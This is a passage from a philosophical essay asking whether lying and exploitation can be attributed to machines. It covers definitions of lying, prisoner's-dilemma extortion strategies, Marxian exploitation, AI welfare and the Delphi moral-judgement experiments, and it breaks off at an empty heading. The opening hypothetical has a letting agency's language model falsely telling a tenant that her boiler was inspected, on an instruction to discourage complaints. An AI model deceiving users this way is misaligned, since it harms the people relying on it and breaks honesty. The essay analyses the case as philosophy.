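Suppose the tenant's letting agency uses a language model to answer enquiries. The model has the maintenance file, which records no visit to her boiler this year, and the agency has instructed it to keep tenants from complaining to the council. When she asks whether anyone has inspected the boiler, the model replies that an engineer did so in March. An auditor then gives another copy of the model the same file but not the instruction. He asks it the same question three times, and also whether her safety certificate is up to date and whether she needs an appointment. Every answer implies, correctly, that nobody has inspected the boiler.

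| Account | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|
| Consistency test, as in the MASK benchmark | A lie, because it contradicts the neutral answers, which agree with one another |
| Traditional definition | A lie if the model believed there had been no inspection and intended her to believe there had been one |
| Carson | A lie if the model believed the reply was at least probably false and guaranteed its truth |
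| Saul | A lie if the model believed the reply was false and took itself to be guaranteeing its truth |
| Assertion requires sanctions | Not a lie by the model, because the tenant cannot sanction it |
| The agency is the speaker | A lie by the agency if someone there believed that nobody had inspected the boiler |
| Frankfurt | Bullshit if the model was indifferent to whether there had been an inspection |

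The definitions would disagree more if the story changed slightly. If an engineer had come in March and forgotten to record it, the model's reply would be true by accident, like Ibbieta's, and Carson's definition would no longer count it as a lie. If the tenant had already sent the model a copy of the file and it still insisted that an engineer had come, it could hardly intend to deceive her, so only Carson and Saul could call its reply a lie. If it had answered that engineers inspected boilers in her building in March, which was true of the flat downstairs, it would have misled her without lying.

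The auditor's test is good evidence that the model was not simply misinformed, but it concerns another copy in another conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that, in two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a single case depended on the line of reasoning the model had started on. Evidence from the tenant's own conversation would be better. If the model avoided her request for the certificate and marked her boiler as overdue in the agency's calendar, the missing inspection would clearly be affecting what it did. We could then reasonably say that it believed there had been no inspection, at least in the sense Smolin and Wilder tested. It would be harder to show that it had guaranteed anything to her, since she could not hold it accountable for what it said.

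She could complain to the agency instead. But suppose nobody there, including the manager who wrote the instruction, had ever looked at her file. Then nobody at the agency believed that the reply was false. If only the agency can assert things through the model, nobody lied to her, even though the reply contradicted the agency's own records. The manager wanted tenants to hear whatever would keep them quiet, and he did not care whether it was true. Wiener's phrase about statements irrelevant to the truth fits the manager's policy better than the machine, which had her file.

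## Exploitation: payoffs, interests and unfairness

Even if nobody lied to the tenant, the letting agency may be exploiting her. It charges her full rent for a flat whose boiler nobody has inspected, and she stays because she cannot afford to move. This can be exploitation without anyone asserting anything or believing it to be false, as long as one party gains too much from the other. "Exploitation" therefore looks easier to define for automata than "lie", because we can measure and compare gains.

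### A strategy that fixes the shares

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, which game theorists call the sucker's payoff. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does. Two players who meet once and care only about their own payoffs will therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 3. If they play many rounds, each can respond to what the other did before, and cooperating may be the better choice.

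A strategy for the repeated game can be an automaton. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Other strategies use chance. If a strategy depends only on the previous round, its play after the first round can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some of these simple automata can dictate how the two players share their gains. Let a player's surplus be the amount by which its average score exceeds 1, the payoff when both defect. An extorter *X* with factor *χ* ensures that, whatever its opponent *Y* does:

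*X*'s surplus = *χ* × *Y*'s surplus

If *χ* is 1, the players gain equally, and tit-for-tat is an example. If *χ* is 3, the extorter gains three times as much as its opponent. One strategy that achieves this works as follows:

| Last round | Extorter's surplus minus three times the opponent's | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
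| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 − (−3) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating, the extorter starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, then adds 1/26 of the gap in the middle column. It becomes less likely to cooperate when its surplus is less than three times the opponent's, and more likely to when its surplus is greater than that. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this kind of negative feedback works. A probability cannot rise or fall for ever, so over a long game the changes must average zero. The gap therefore also averages zero, however the opponent plays.

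Suppose the opponent always cooperates. The extorter switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 4/26 and switches back with probability 7/26, so in the long run it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It scores (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. The cooperator scores (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 30/11 and 10/11.

The cooperator cannot improve on 1.91 by playing differently. If it always defects, for example, the extorter soon does the same and both get 1. So if an opponent only adjusts its play to raise its own score, Press and Dyson say, the extorter can leave the strategy running and go to lunch. An opponent who realises that the extorter might change strategy can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, and hope that he settles for less. But if he has left the strategy running, she gives up points for nothing.

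A player can extort, or resist extortion, without understanding the game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), programs that learned by playing against simpler learners arrived at extortion strategies close to Press and Dyson's. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter scores less the more it demands. An extorter that adjusts its extortion factor to raise its own score against one of these strategies eventually lowers the factor to 1.

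### How extorters fare

Extorters do badly against one another. Neither will cooperate once both have defected, so they end up with 1 each. This matters in an evolving population because the more successful extorters are, the more often they meet. Adami and Hintze (2012) conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is not evolutionarily stable. In the simulations of Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extorters helped to break up populations of constant defectors, but more cooperative strategies then replaced them. Extorters persisted only in populations of about ten or fewer, where beating one's few rivals matters more than scoring well. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that larger populations move towards "generous" strategies, which always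 return cooperation, punish defection only mildly and never score more than their opponents.

Extortion can last when the two sides belong to separate populations, because extorters then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. So the failure of extortion in a single population isn't evidence that unfair arrangements tend to disappear.

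Experiments with people gave conflicting results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students play against programs without telling them what their opponents were. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), Xu, Zhou and colleagues told 64 students that they faced a computer and let them play much longer.

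| | Hilbe and colleagues, 2014 | Xu and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 60 | 500 |
| Human cooperation with extorters | 34.2% | 68.4% |
| Human cooperation with generous programs | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| More profitable program | Generous, by over 18% | Extortionate, by 30% |

In both experiments the extorters outscored the people they played. In the longer one they averaged 2.94 points a round, while their opponents averaged 1.70. But in the shorter one many students withheld cooperation even though this cost them money. Each drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation rate against a strong extorter cost the student about 1.1 cents a round and the extorter 2.9 cents.

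Xu and colleagues suggest that their students behaved differently because they had more time to learn and knew that no person was treating them unfairly. The extra time can't fully explain the difference, since their students already cooperated with the extorter 56% of the time in the first 100 rounds. Knowing that the opponent was a computer probably mattered, though the students also came from different countries. If that knowledge did matter, people resent an unequal split partly because of who is imposing it, and the payoffs don't include that.

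People also try to extort one another. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which only one side could profit from extortion. When partners could see how often a player had cooperated, 10 of the 29 players who could profit from extortion earned more than they would have from full cooperation. When partners saw only the player's last move, none of the 27 did. Having more power also helps people extort. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round and those who did not earned 22.1, while the extorters' partners' earnings fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1.

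One difficulty with defining exploitation as holding someone to a small share of the gains is that the factor depends on the units. If we measured the opponent's payoffs in units a third as large, its surplus would be three times as big a number, and the factor of 3 would become 1, though the game would be the same. Money gives us a common unit, but a pound may matter much more to one player than to the other. To say that one player gains more in a morally important sense, we have to know what the payoffs are worth to each player. When two programs play for points, there may be no fact about what the points are worth to them.

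### The exploitation of steel

Karl Marx's theory also reduces exploitation to a ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that he divided the working day into two parts. In one, the worker produces the equivalent of her wages, and in the other she produces a surplus for her employer. The rate of exploitation is:

*S* / *V*

Here *V* is the labour needed to produce what her wages buy, and *S* is the rest of the labour she does.

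Suppose an economy produces only grain and steel. Growing four sacks of grain takes four days' work and wears out one bar of steel in tools. Making a bar of steel takes two days' work. Workers earn half a sack of grain a day. Including the work needed to make the steel, four sacks take six days' work, so half a sack takes three quarters of a day. In an eight-hour day, a worker therefore spends six hours replacing what she eats and two hours producing a surplus. The rate of exploitation is 2/6, or about 33%.

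*A progress report on Marxian economic theory* (Yoshihara, 2016) describes a theorem that the economist Nobuo Okishio published in 1963. In simple economies like this one, profits are positive if and only if workers do surplus labour. The theorem seemed to confirm Marx's view that profit depends on exploiting workers.

However, we can do the same calculation for steel. No steel goes directly into making a bar of steel, but the two days' work costs a sack of grain in wages. Growing that sack wears out a quarter of a bar and takes a day's work, which costs another half-sack. Growing the half-sack wears out an eighth of a bar, and so on:

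1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2

It therefore takes only half a bar of steel to produce a whole bar. By Marx's formula, the rate of exploitation of steel is 100%, three times the rate for workers. If wages rose to two thirds of a sack, workers would need the whole day to replace what they ate, and producing a bar of steel would use up a whole bar. Profits and both rates of exploitation would then be zero.

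John Roemer and other economists proved a general result of this kind, the generalized commodity exploitation theorem. In these simple economies, profits are positive if and only if every basic commodity is "exploited" in the same formal sense as labour. A basic commodity is one used, directly or indirectly, to produce everything else. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff made much the same point about corn.

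The theorem shows that Marx's ratio measures whether the economy produces more than it uses up, and that we can measure this in hours of labour, bars of steel or sacks of grain. The ratio describes the workers correctly, but we can calculate the same kind of ratio for steel, and nobody thinks this shows that steel is wronged. A worker could have spent her two surplus hours with her children or working for herself, while no other use would be better for the steel. We need this difference to accuse anyone of exploitation, and the formula doesn't include it.

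A Marxist can reply that we shouldn't read the formula in isolation. Schweickart (1992), in *On the Exploitation of Cotton, Corn and Labor*, grants that the symbols alone don't distinguish technical conditions, such as how much steel a plough takes, from social ones, such as the length of the working day. He thinks the distinction becomes clear once we interpret the symbols as describing an economy. He also holds that getting more labour out of workers than their wages embody is not exploitation unless the workers are compelled, for instance by property laws that keep them from the tools and land they would need to work for themselves. This is a good defence of Marx, but it implies that the ratio doesn't define exploitation.

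In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), Roemer made the more radical proposal to judge exploitation by the effects of an unjust distribution of productive assets instead of by the unequal exchange of labour. His test imagines a group leaving society with a certain share of society's assets. Roughly, the rest of society exploits the group if leaving would make the group better off and everyone else worse off. To test for feudal exploitation, we imagine serfs leaving with the land and labour they already have. To test for capitalist exploitation, we imagine workers leaving with an equal share of everything that people can own and transfer.

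An automaton could apply this test if someone told it which share to use, but choosing the share means deciding who ought to have what. The test can also give odd results. The philosopher Jon Elster imagined a puritan group that works hard only because it enjoys comparing itself with a lazy group next door, which it believes is damned. The lazy group wrongly blames the puritans' grim lives on their long hours, so it works less than it otherwise would. The lazy group would be better off leaving, and the puritans would be worse off if it did, so the test implies that the puritans are exploiting it, which is hard to believe. Roemer added the condition that exploiters must dominate the people they exploit, but admitted he had no clear account of domination.

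### Unfair advantage and vulnerability

In a standard example from the debate about what makes a deal exploitative, a seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gains about $999,000 from the deal and the seller gains about $1,000. If exploiting people meant taking most of the joint gain, the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

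Alan Wertheimer, who wrote an influential book on exploitation in 1996, thinks exploiters take unfair advantage of people. The hiker is much better off than she would be with no deal, but worse off than she would be with a fair one, because she should have paid far less. Wertheimer suggests that a fair price is the one people would pay in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extorter's surplus is measured from the payoff when both defect, which is closer to having no deal than to a fair one. Wertheimer's account needs a different baseline, which is what each party should have got.

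It is hard to say which kinds of pressure make a price unfair. A woman who has forgotten her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but the seller isn't exploiting her by charging his usual price. That might change if she were starving or if someone had stolen her lunch. Two sales could therefore have the same price and give the buyer the same gain, even if only one was exploitative. To tell them apart, we would need to know how desperate each buyer was and why, and to judge which sorts of desperation a seller may profit from.

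Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, defines exploiting a person as making use of her or her abilities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This definition doesn't require unfairness, and exploitation need not be wrong. A chess player who attacks a weakness in his opponent's defence exploits it without treating her badly. According to Wood, we usually object to exploitation because we think it is shameful to use people's vulnerabilities in this way and degrading to have it done to us.

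Wood's definition of exploitation does not depend on the idea of a fair price, but it requires more than payoffs. Someone is vulnerable only if things can go badly for her, so she must have interests. If interests can come from need, as Jonas's account suggests, Wood's definition extends naturally beyond people. A predatory firefly takes advantage of a male's need for a mate, and she could do this even if both were automata. But we would not say that she had acted shamefully unless she belonged to a community with some standard of how its members should treat one another.

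Exploiters normally have to benefit, so their interests matter too. Suppose the letting agency uses a program that tries out different rent increases and keeps the ones that bring in the most money. It ends up charging more to families with children at the local school, because they rarely move. The program has found and used a vulnerability, but it has gained nothing. The money goes to the landlords and the agency, so if anyone is exploiting these families, they are.

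But nobody at the agency chose to target families, and some philosophers think exploiters must be to blame for what they do. Benjamin Ferguson argues that someone exploits another person only if he gains unfairly from her and either believes, or ought to believe, that his gains wrong her. A manager who never asks which tenants are paying the higher rents might meet this condition, but the program would meet it only if it could have beliefs about wronging people and we could reasonably expect it to have them.

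### Selfish genes

Scientists often borrow words like "extortion" and "generous" and give them technical definitions. The best-known dispute about this concerns Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which explains evolution as competition between genes to leave copies of themselves. In *Gene-Juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley objected that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous, because selfishness requires motives. She also thought the language encouraged a false and gloomy view of human nature.

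Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that Midgley had missed his definition. In *The Selfish Gene*, he had defined selfish behaviour as behaviour that improves an entity's own chances of survival at another's expense. Genes can meet this definition because it concerns effects rather than motives. Biologists commonly used the word this way, and he thought a philosopher should have recognised it as a technical term.

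Dawkins was right about his definition, since a scientist may redefine a word if the new meaning is clear. Pointing out that genes have no feelings doesn't refute a theory about genes. But Midgley had good reason to worry about mixing the two meanings. In his first chapter, Dawkins urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish". This doesn't follow from the theory. A gene that makes parents devoted to their children may spread because of that devotion, and it would then be selfish in Dawkins's sense even though the parents were not selfish at all. In the thirtieth-anniversary edition, he agreed that the remark was misleading and asked readers to ignore it.

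We can treat Press and Dyson's "extortion" in the same way. The word is harmless as a name for a fixed ratio between two scores. An ordinary extorter makes threats and deserves blame for them, but the ratio implies neither threats nor blame. We are more likely to forget this when the "exploited" party is a worker than when it is steel, and we may then not notice whether we are measuring her surplus labour or accusing her employer.

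### Could a machine be a victim?

Companies gain a great deal from the work of language models and pay them nothing. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally, because they may be conscious or have goals of their own in a rich enough sense. They don't claim that any existing system does, but if one did, we could ask whether its owners were exploiting it.

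The score that training raises does not measure the system's interests. If engineers changed the sign of every score and adjusted the training procedure to lower the total instead of raising it, they would end up with exactly the same system. A high score is therefore not good for the system just because training favours it, any more than 5 points are good for a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma.

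Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini offer a better argument in *AI Wellbeing*. Language agents combine a language model with a memory and a way of making plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some of these agents plausibly have beliefs and desires, and that on several leading theories of wellbeing this is enough for things to go well or badly for them. For example, if wellbeing means getting what one wants, an agent that wants to finish a project is worse off when someone stops it. Critics can deny that such a system really wants anything, or insist that only conscious beings have wellbeing. But if desires are enough, the argument shows that a machine might have interests without a body to feed.

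Even if a machine had interests, it would be hard to say what fair treatment would involve. Wertheimer judges fairness by the price people would agree on in a competitive market, but a system that cannot refuse work or spend money has no price at which it would sell. Others think a fair deal must at least meet the weaker party's basic needs. A machine might need only electricity, which its owners already supply for their own reasons. Supplying it does not seem enough to make the treatment fair, since slave owners also fed their slaves.

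Engineers may also be able to choose what the machine wants. They could build one that wanted only to work for its owners, and it would never complain about the terms. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen argued that this could be permissible because the robot would be doing what it most wanted. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree, arguing in a 2020 paper on the design of AI systems that if a machine has the moral standing of a human being, its makers should give it a proper sense of its own worth and not make it content to be a servant.

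We don't accept a person's contentment as proof of fair treatment. If parents brought up a girl to believe that she deserved nothing, and she later worked cheerfully for no pay, we would say that her employer was exploiting her. We can say this partly because she had other interests, such as making friends, learning a trade or having a home of her own, which her upbringing taught her to ignore. A machine whose makers gave it a single desire from the start may have had no other interests for them to suppress. In that case, if its owners are exploiting it, the unfairness must lie in their decision to make it that way. We can't explain what they should have done instead by pointing to what would have been better for the machine.

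## Whether moral words follow a pattern a machine could learn

No simple measure of payoffs or labour picks out exploitation, but a machine may not need one. Engineers could train a program on thousands of descriptions of deals that people had labelled as exploitative or fair, without giving it a rule for telling them apart. The program would respond only to physical patterns in its input. Some philosophers doubt that it could label new deals as well as a thoughtful person does, because they think exploitative deals share nothing it could detect. Others reply that people learn the word from examples, so there must be a pattern to learn. Even if they are right, a program that sorts deals correctly may not understand what exploitation is.

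### What an outsider might miss

In his 1981 article *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, John McDowell argued against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, who did not think that values were features of the world. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, the view McDowell was attacking separates a thick concept into a description and an evaluation, and implies that someone could master the concept without evaluating anything. On this view, to call a deal exploitative is to notice some neutral feature of it and disapprove of the deal because of that feature. A visitor who did not share our disapproval could still learn to notice the feature by watching us use the word, and could then predict which new deals we would apply it to.

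McDowell doubted that the visitor could. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) explains McDowell's reason using the idea of a concept's "shape", which is whatever all the things it covers have in common. McDowell thought that the things an evaluative word covers may have nothing in common that we can describe without evaluating them. In that case, the visitor has no neutral feature to find. Inventing a neutral word for the same things would not help her if she could learn it only by first mastering the evaluative one.

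Tact is a plausible example. Roberts points out that it can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, but also to stay and draw attention to oneself. It can even be tactful to interrupt someone rudely, if this stops him from embarrassing himself. Exploitation varies in the same way. A landlord may exploit a tenant by charging her too much, and a religious leader may exploit his followers by accepting their unpaid work. But a museum also accepts unpaid work from devoted volunteers, and usually nobody objects.

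McDowell thought that evaluations depend on the facts. Most philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that if one deal is exploitative and another is not, the two must also differ in some other way. But this does not require all exploitative deals to share a neutral feature. Similarly, a real banknote and a forgery must differ in their material or history, but coins, banknotes and shells have no physical feature in common that makes them money.

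Money has a shape in an economist's vocabulary, since people accept all of it in exchange for other things. A word can therefore be shapeless in another vocabulary without being evaluative. It may be just as hard to say what all chairs have in common in terms of their materials and measurements, yet machines can learn to recognise chairs. Shapelessness would be a special obstacle for moral words only if it were impossible to find what their cases share without evaluating them.

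Roberts argues that the visitor's difficulties would not prove this. Perhaps "tactful" means that an act is good because it has certain neutral features, to do with concern for people's feelings, that make any act good, but doesn't specify those features. "Exploitative" could similarly describe deals that are bad because of unspecified features to do with someone's weakness. The visitor would then learn so little from the word's meaning that she would find our judgements very hard, but not impossible, to predict. Roberts thinks there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness. The difference between "very hard" and "impossible" matters a good deal because a machine, unlike the visitor, can compare millions of cases.

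### Learning a word from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, draw attention to how much our moral judgements depend on neutral information. We hear that someone broke a promise and conclude that she acted wrongly. We then hear that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first judgement. Their argument against shapelessness goes roughly like this:

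1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases.
3. If the old and new cases had nothing in common, they could do this only by luck.
4. Therefore, the cases have something in common, and we could in principle describe it in neutral terms.

The pattern does not have to be simple, and nobody has to be able to state it. Most of us recognise a friend's face without being able to say what distinguishes it from others.

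A calculation shows why the third step is so plausible. Suppose we describe each deal by answering 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the buyer was hungry. This gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions, which can be divided into exploitative and fair in 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways. If a teacher labels 1,000 of the descriptions, 2 to the power of 1,047,576 divisions still fit her labels. For any deal she has not labelled, half of these divisions count it as exploitative. A learner who considered every division equally likely would therefore do no better than chance on new deals. To succeed, he must consider some divisions likelier than others, and the division people actually use must be among the likelier ones. This is close to Kripke's problem about addition, where past answers fit more than one rule.

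Defenders of McDowell can accept all this and reply that the pattern is visible only from an evaluative point of view. A child learning the word "unfair" already minds when her brother gets the bigger slice of cake. Her resentment leads her to expect certain divisions and not others, and it helps her see what the cake has in common with a game in which somebody cheats. As Roberts puts it, the concept has an evaluative shape, even if that only means that all tactful acts are tactful. Telling a pupil this would be useless, but if her own reactions already guide her, she doesn't need to be told what the cases have in common.

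However, the child's reactions have physical causes too. If light and sound cause her resentment, and her resentment causes her to say "unfair", then someone who had a complete account of her brain and felt no resentment himself could predict when she will say it. So there is at least one neutral way to classify the cases, by whether they would make people with her upbringing say "unfair". If people are automata, then some automata already classify the cases as people do.

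But this only classifies what people *call* unfair, and they can be wrong. The child may say it is unfair when her sick brother gets more attention than she does. To list what is actually unfair, we would have to decide which of people's reactions were mistaken, and that is an evaluation. The argument from finite learning therefore gives good reason to think our *use* of moral words has a pattern a machine could learn, but it does less to show that everything unfair shares a neutral feature. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, goes further and finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in the work of Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

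If shapelessness is true, Roberts argues, two acts could share all their own neutral features and yet only one be tactful, because their circumstances differ. To guarantee the same verdict on both, we might have to compare everything in the worlds where they took place. No description of a deal that a program could read would then be long enough to guarantee the right verdict. The same limit applies to people, who still judge reasonably well from short descriptions.

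### Training a program on moral judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, tested how much of this pattern a program can learn. They gathered 1.7 million moral judgements, mainly from educated white Americans paid to do such tasks online, and trained a language model called Delphi on them. Given a short description such as "helping a friend spread fake news", Delphi had to produce a verdict such as "it's bad".

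On cases it had not seen in training, Delphi's verdicts matched those of the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched them 79.5% of the time without examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, or fewer than 2,000 judgements. Its verdicts also changed sensibly with the circumstances. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 further cases that added circumstances to a simple act. Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases.

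These results support the view that people's use of moral words has a learnable pattern. But Delphi is a poor stand-in for McDowell's visitor. Before it was trained on any of the judgements, the underlying model had learned from a huge amount of text by people who praise and blame one another. The descriptions it judged also often contained moral words. One was about mowing the lawn with a mower "you stole from your neighbour", and another was about raising your voice in a library because you had "lied to others" that it was burning. Someone had already decided that these acts were theft and lying. In the visitor's position, Delphi would have had to work this out from who took what, who said what and what they knew.

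Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the pattern is easier to see from the evaluative side. "Hate speech" is a thick term, and they trained Delphi to recognise it from a few hundred examples at most. They gave the same training to two similar models that had not learned from the moral judgements. Delphi beat the better of them by about 4% on one collection of posts and 6% on another. Learning from the moral judgements, if we think of it as a moral education, may have helped Delphi recognise what hateful posts have in common. But 28,000 of those judgements were about offensive posts and social prejudice, so Delphi may instead have benefited from practice at a similar task.

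Delphi's mistakes show how the pattern in what people say can differ from what is right. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and about 6% of those on groups defined by wealth or class. Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to identify these mistakes, since Delphi had learned from the crowdworkers' judgements. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi rejected only 0.2%. The difference may not be an inconsistency, because the original sentence can also mean that poor people's rights are respected in practice, which is often false.

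Other answers suggest that Delphi extended the pattern poorly to cases very different from its training examples. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking an early public version about buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The order of these verdicts is sensible, but few parents would set the limit that high.

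### Rewording and relevance

A program could do well on tests like these by learning which sentences people disapprove of, without learning much about the acts those sentences describe. One way to check is to describe the same act in different words. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that most of the language models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, while people did not. When they reworded a question so that "no" recommended the opposite act, the models' advice often reversed. If a person's advice about whether to keep a promise depended on how the question was phrased, he would not seem to have a view about the promise.

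Another way is to hide the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Most tests of moral judgement use questions that leave out nearly everything irrelevant. Researchers compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, and found that the models generally did better than ordinary people on these standard cases. When the researchers wrote new cases that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, several of the models did worse than people. This bears directly on McDowell's argument, because he thought that someone who did not share our outlook would be unable to pick out what mattered. But companies have since replaced these models with more capable ones, and further training may be able to remove this weakness.

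The two philosophical arguments make different predictions, and not every result bears on both.

| Result | Bearing on shapelessness | Bearing on the argument from finite learning |
|---|---|---|
| A program trained on people's moral talk judges new cases well | Slight, because it has learned from people who share the outlook | Supports the claim that people's use of the word has a pattern |
| A program that has seen only neutral descriptions and "yes" or "no" labels judges new cases well | Strong evidence against it, because the program is in the visitor's position | Supports the further claim that the pattern is neutral |
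| A program judges new cases badly | Weak evidence for it, because the program may be a poor learner or need more examples | Slight, because people still manage to learn the word |
| A program's verdict changes when only the wording changes | Slight, because the program may be responding to the wrong thing | Shows that the program has learned a different pattern from the one people use |

Delphi is an example of the first result. The second would be hard to test because ordinary accounts of what people do are full of words like "stole" and "promised". A researcher who removed them all might also remove facts that a person would need to judge the case.

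### The parrot and the speaker

A program that passed every one of these tests for the word "exploitation" would apply it to the right deals, but knowing a word takes more than that. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in 1956 that a person who reports that something is green must respond consistently to green things and also know when to trust her report. She must know, for example, that a blue tie can look green under electric light.

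Robert Brandom developed Sellars's ideas in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares a speaker with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as the speaker. But the speaker knows that if the thing is red, then it is coloured and is not green all over. The parrot infers nothing from its squawk, so Brandom does not think it has the concept of red. On his view, called inferentialism, understanding a word means knowing how to use it in giving and asking for reasons. The shop scale that prints LIE is in the same position as the parrot, and would be even if it never mislabelled a packet.

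Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping. Each participant keeps track of what everyone, including herself, is committed and entitled to. When a speaker asserts something, he commits himself to it and to whatever follows from it. He also allows others to repeat it on his authority, and he takes on a duty to justify it if challenged. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one takes away entitlement to the other. Participants' scores can differ, since one person may think a speaker is committed to something the speaker denies.

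Imagine that the tenant's friend reads the landlord's email about the boiler and tells her, "That was a lie". If the friend knows what he is saying, he must be ready to do several things:

- He must infer that the landlord told her something and did not believe it. He should also conclude that the landlord has probably wronged her, and that she has less reason to rely on what he tells her next.
- If she challenges him, he must defend the charge with evidence about what the landlord knew. It is not enough to show her that the gas company has no record of a visit, because the landlord might have been mistaken.
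- He must withdraw the charge if he learns that the landlord believed what he wrote. He must also give up any conclusion that depended on it, unless he has other grounds.

Now the letting agent admits that he told the landlord an engineer had come. The friend is still entitled to say that nobody inspected the boiler, but no longer entitled to say that the landlord knew this. He should therefore take back "That was a lie" and his warning not to trust the landlord. If he says, "He believed every word of it, but it was still a lie", the tenant may reasonably wonder whether he knows what the word means. If he refuses to take back the accusation, he remains committed to it on the tenant's score, without being entitled to it.

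Delphi could not do any of this, since it judged each description separately and could not revise an earlier verdict. But Jiang and colleagues also built a second system that works a little like scorekeeping. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it rewords the description and splits it into parts, such as shooting a bear and saving your child. It collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these, adds verdicts from ten moral principles such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts conflict. It then looks for the judgement that leaves the least conflict. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally extreme cases of a kind Delphi had got wrong, and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The system does record which verdicts are compatible, but engineers decided what counts as a conflict, and the system neither asks anyone for reasons nor owes anyone reasons for its verdicts.

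Inferentialism also explains why rewording matters so much. On Brandom's view, someone who makes a claim is committed to the same claim in other words, so a program that accepts one wording and rejects the other has failed to grasp its commitment. People are often inconsistent too, so a better test would be to show the program both answers. A person who understands the problem will see that she has to give up one of them, along with anything she had concluded from it. Language models can often do this within a conversation. Whether they are undertaking commitments or only producing the right sentences depends partly on whether anyone can hold them answerable for what they assert.

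If a word's meaning depends on the inferences people draw from it, any disagreement about those inferences seems to be a difference in meaning. Carson infers from "that was a lie" that the statement was false, while a supporter of the traditional definition does not. It would be strange to conclude that they are talking about different things and so don't disagree. Brandom can answer that scorekeepers don't have to draw the same inferences, as long as each keeps track of what follows from the other's claims. This is a reasonable description of what philosophers do when they argue about lying, but it doesn't clearly distinguish someone who has an unusual view of lying from someone who has not understood the word.

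Thick terms raise another difficulty. An atheist who studies the history of religion may know exactly what believers infer from "blasphemy", how they defend the charge and when they withdraw it, but would never accuse anyone of it herself. This counts against the idea that people must share an outlook to understand its words. It also suggests that a program could become an expert on what people infer from "lie" or "exploitation" without ever being committed to an accusation.

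### Giving a damn

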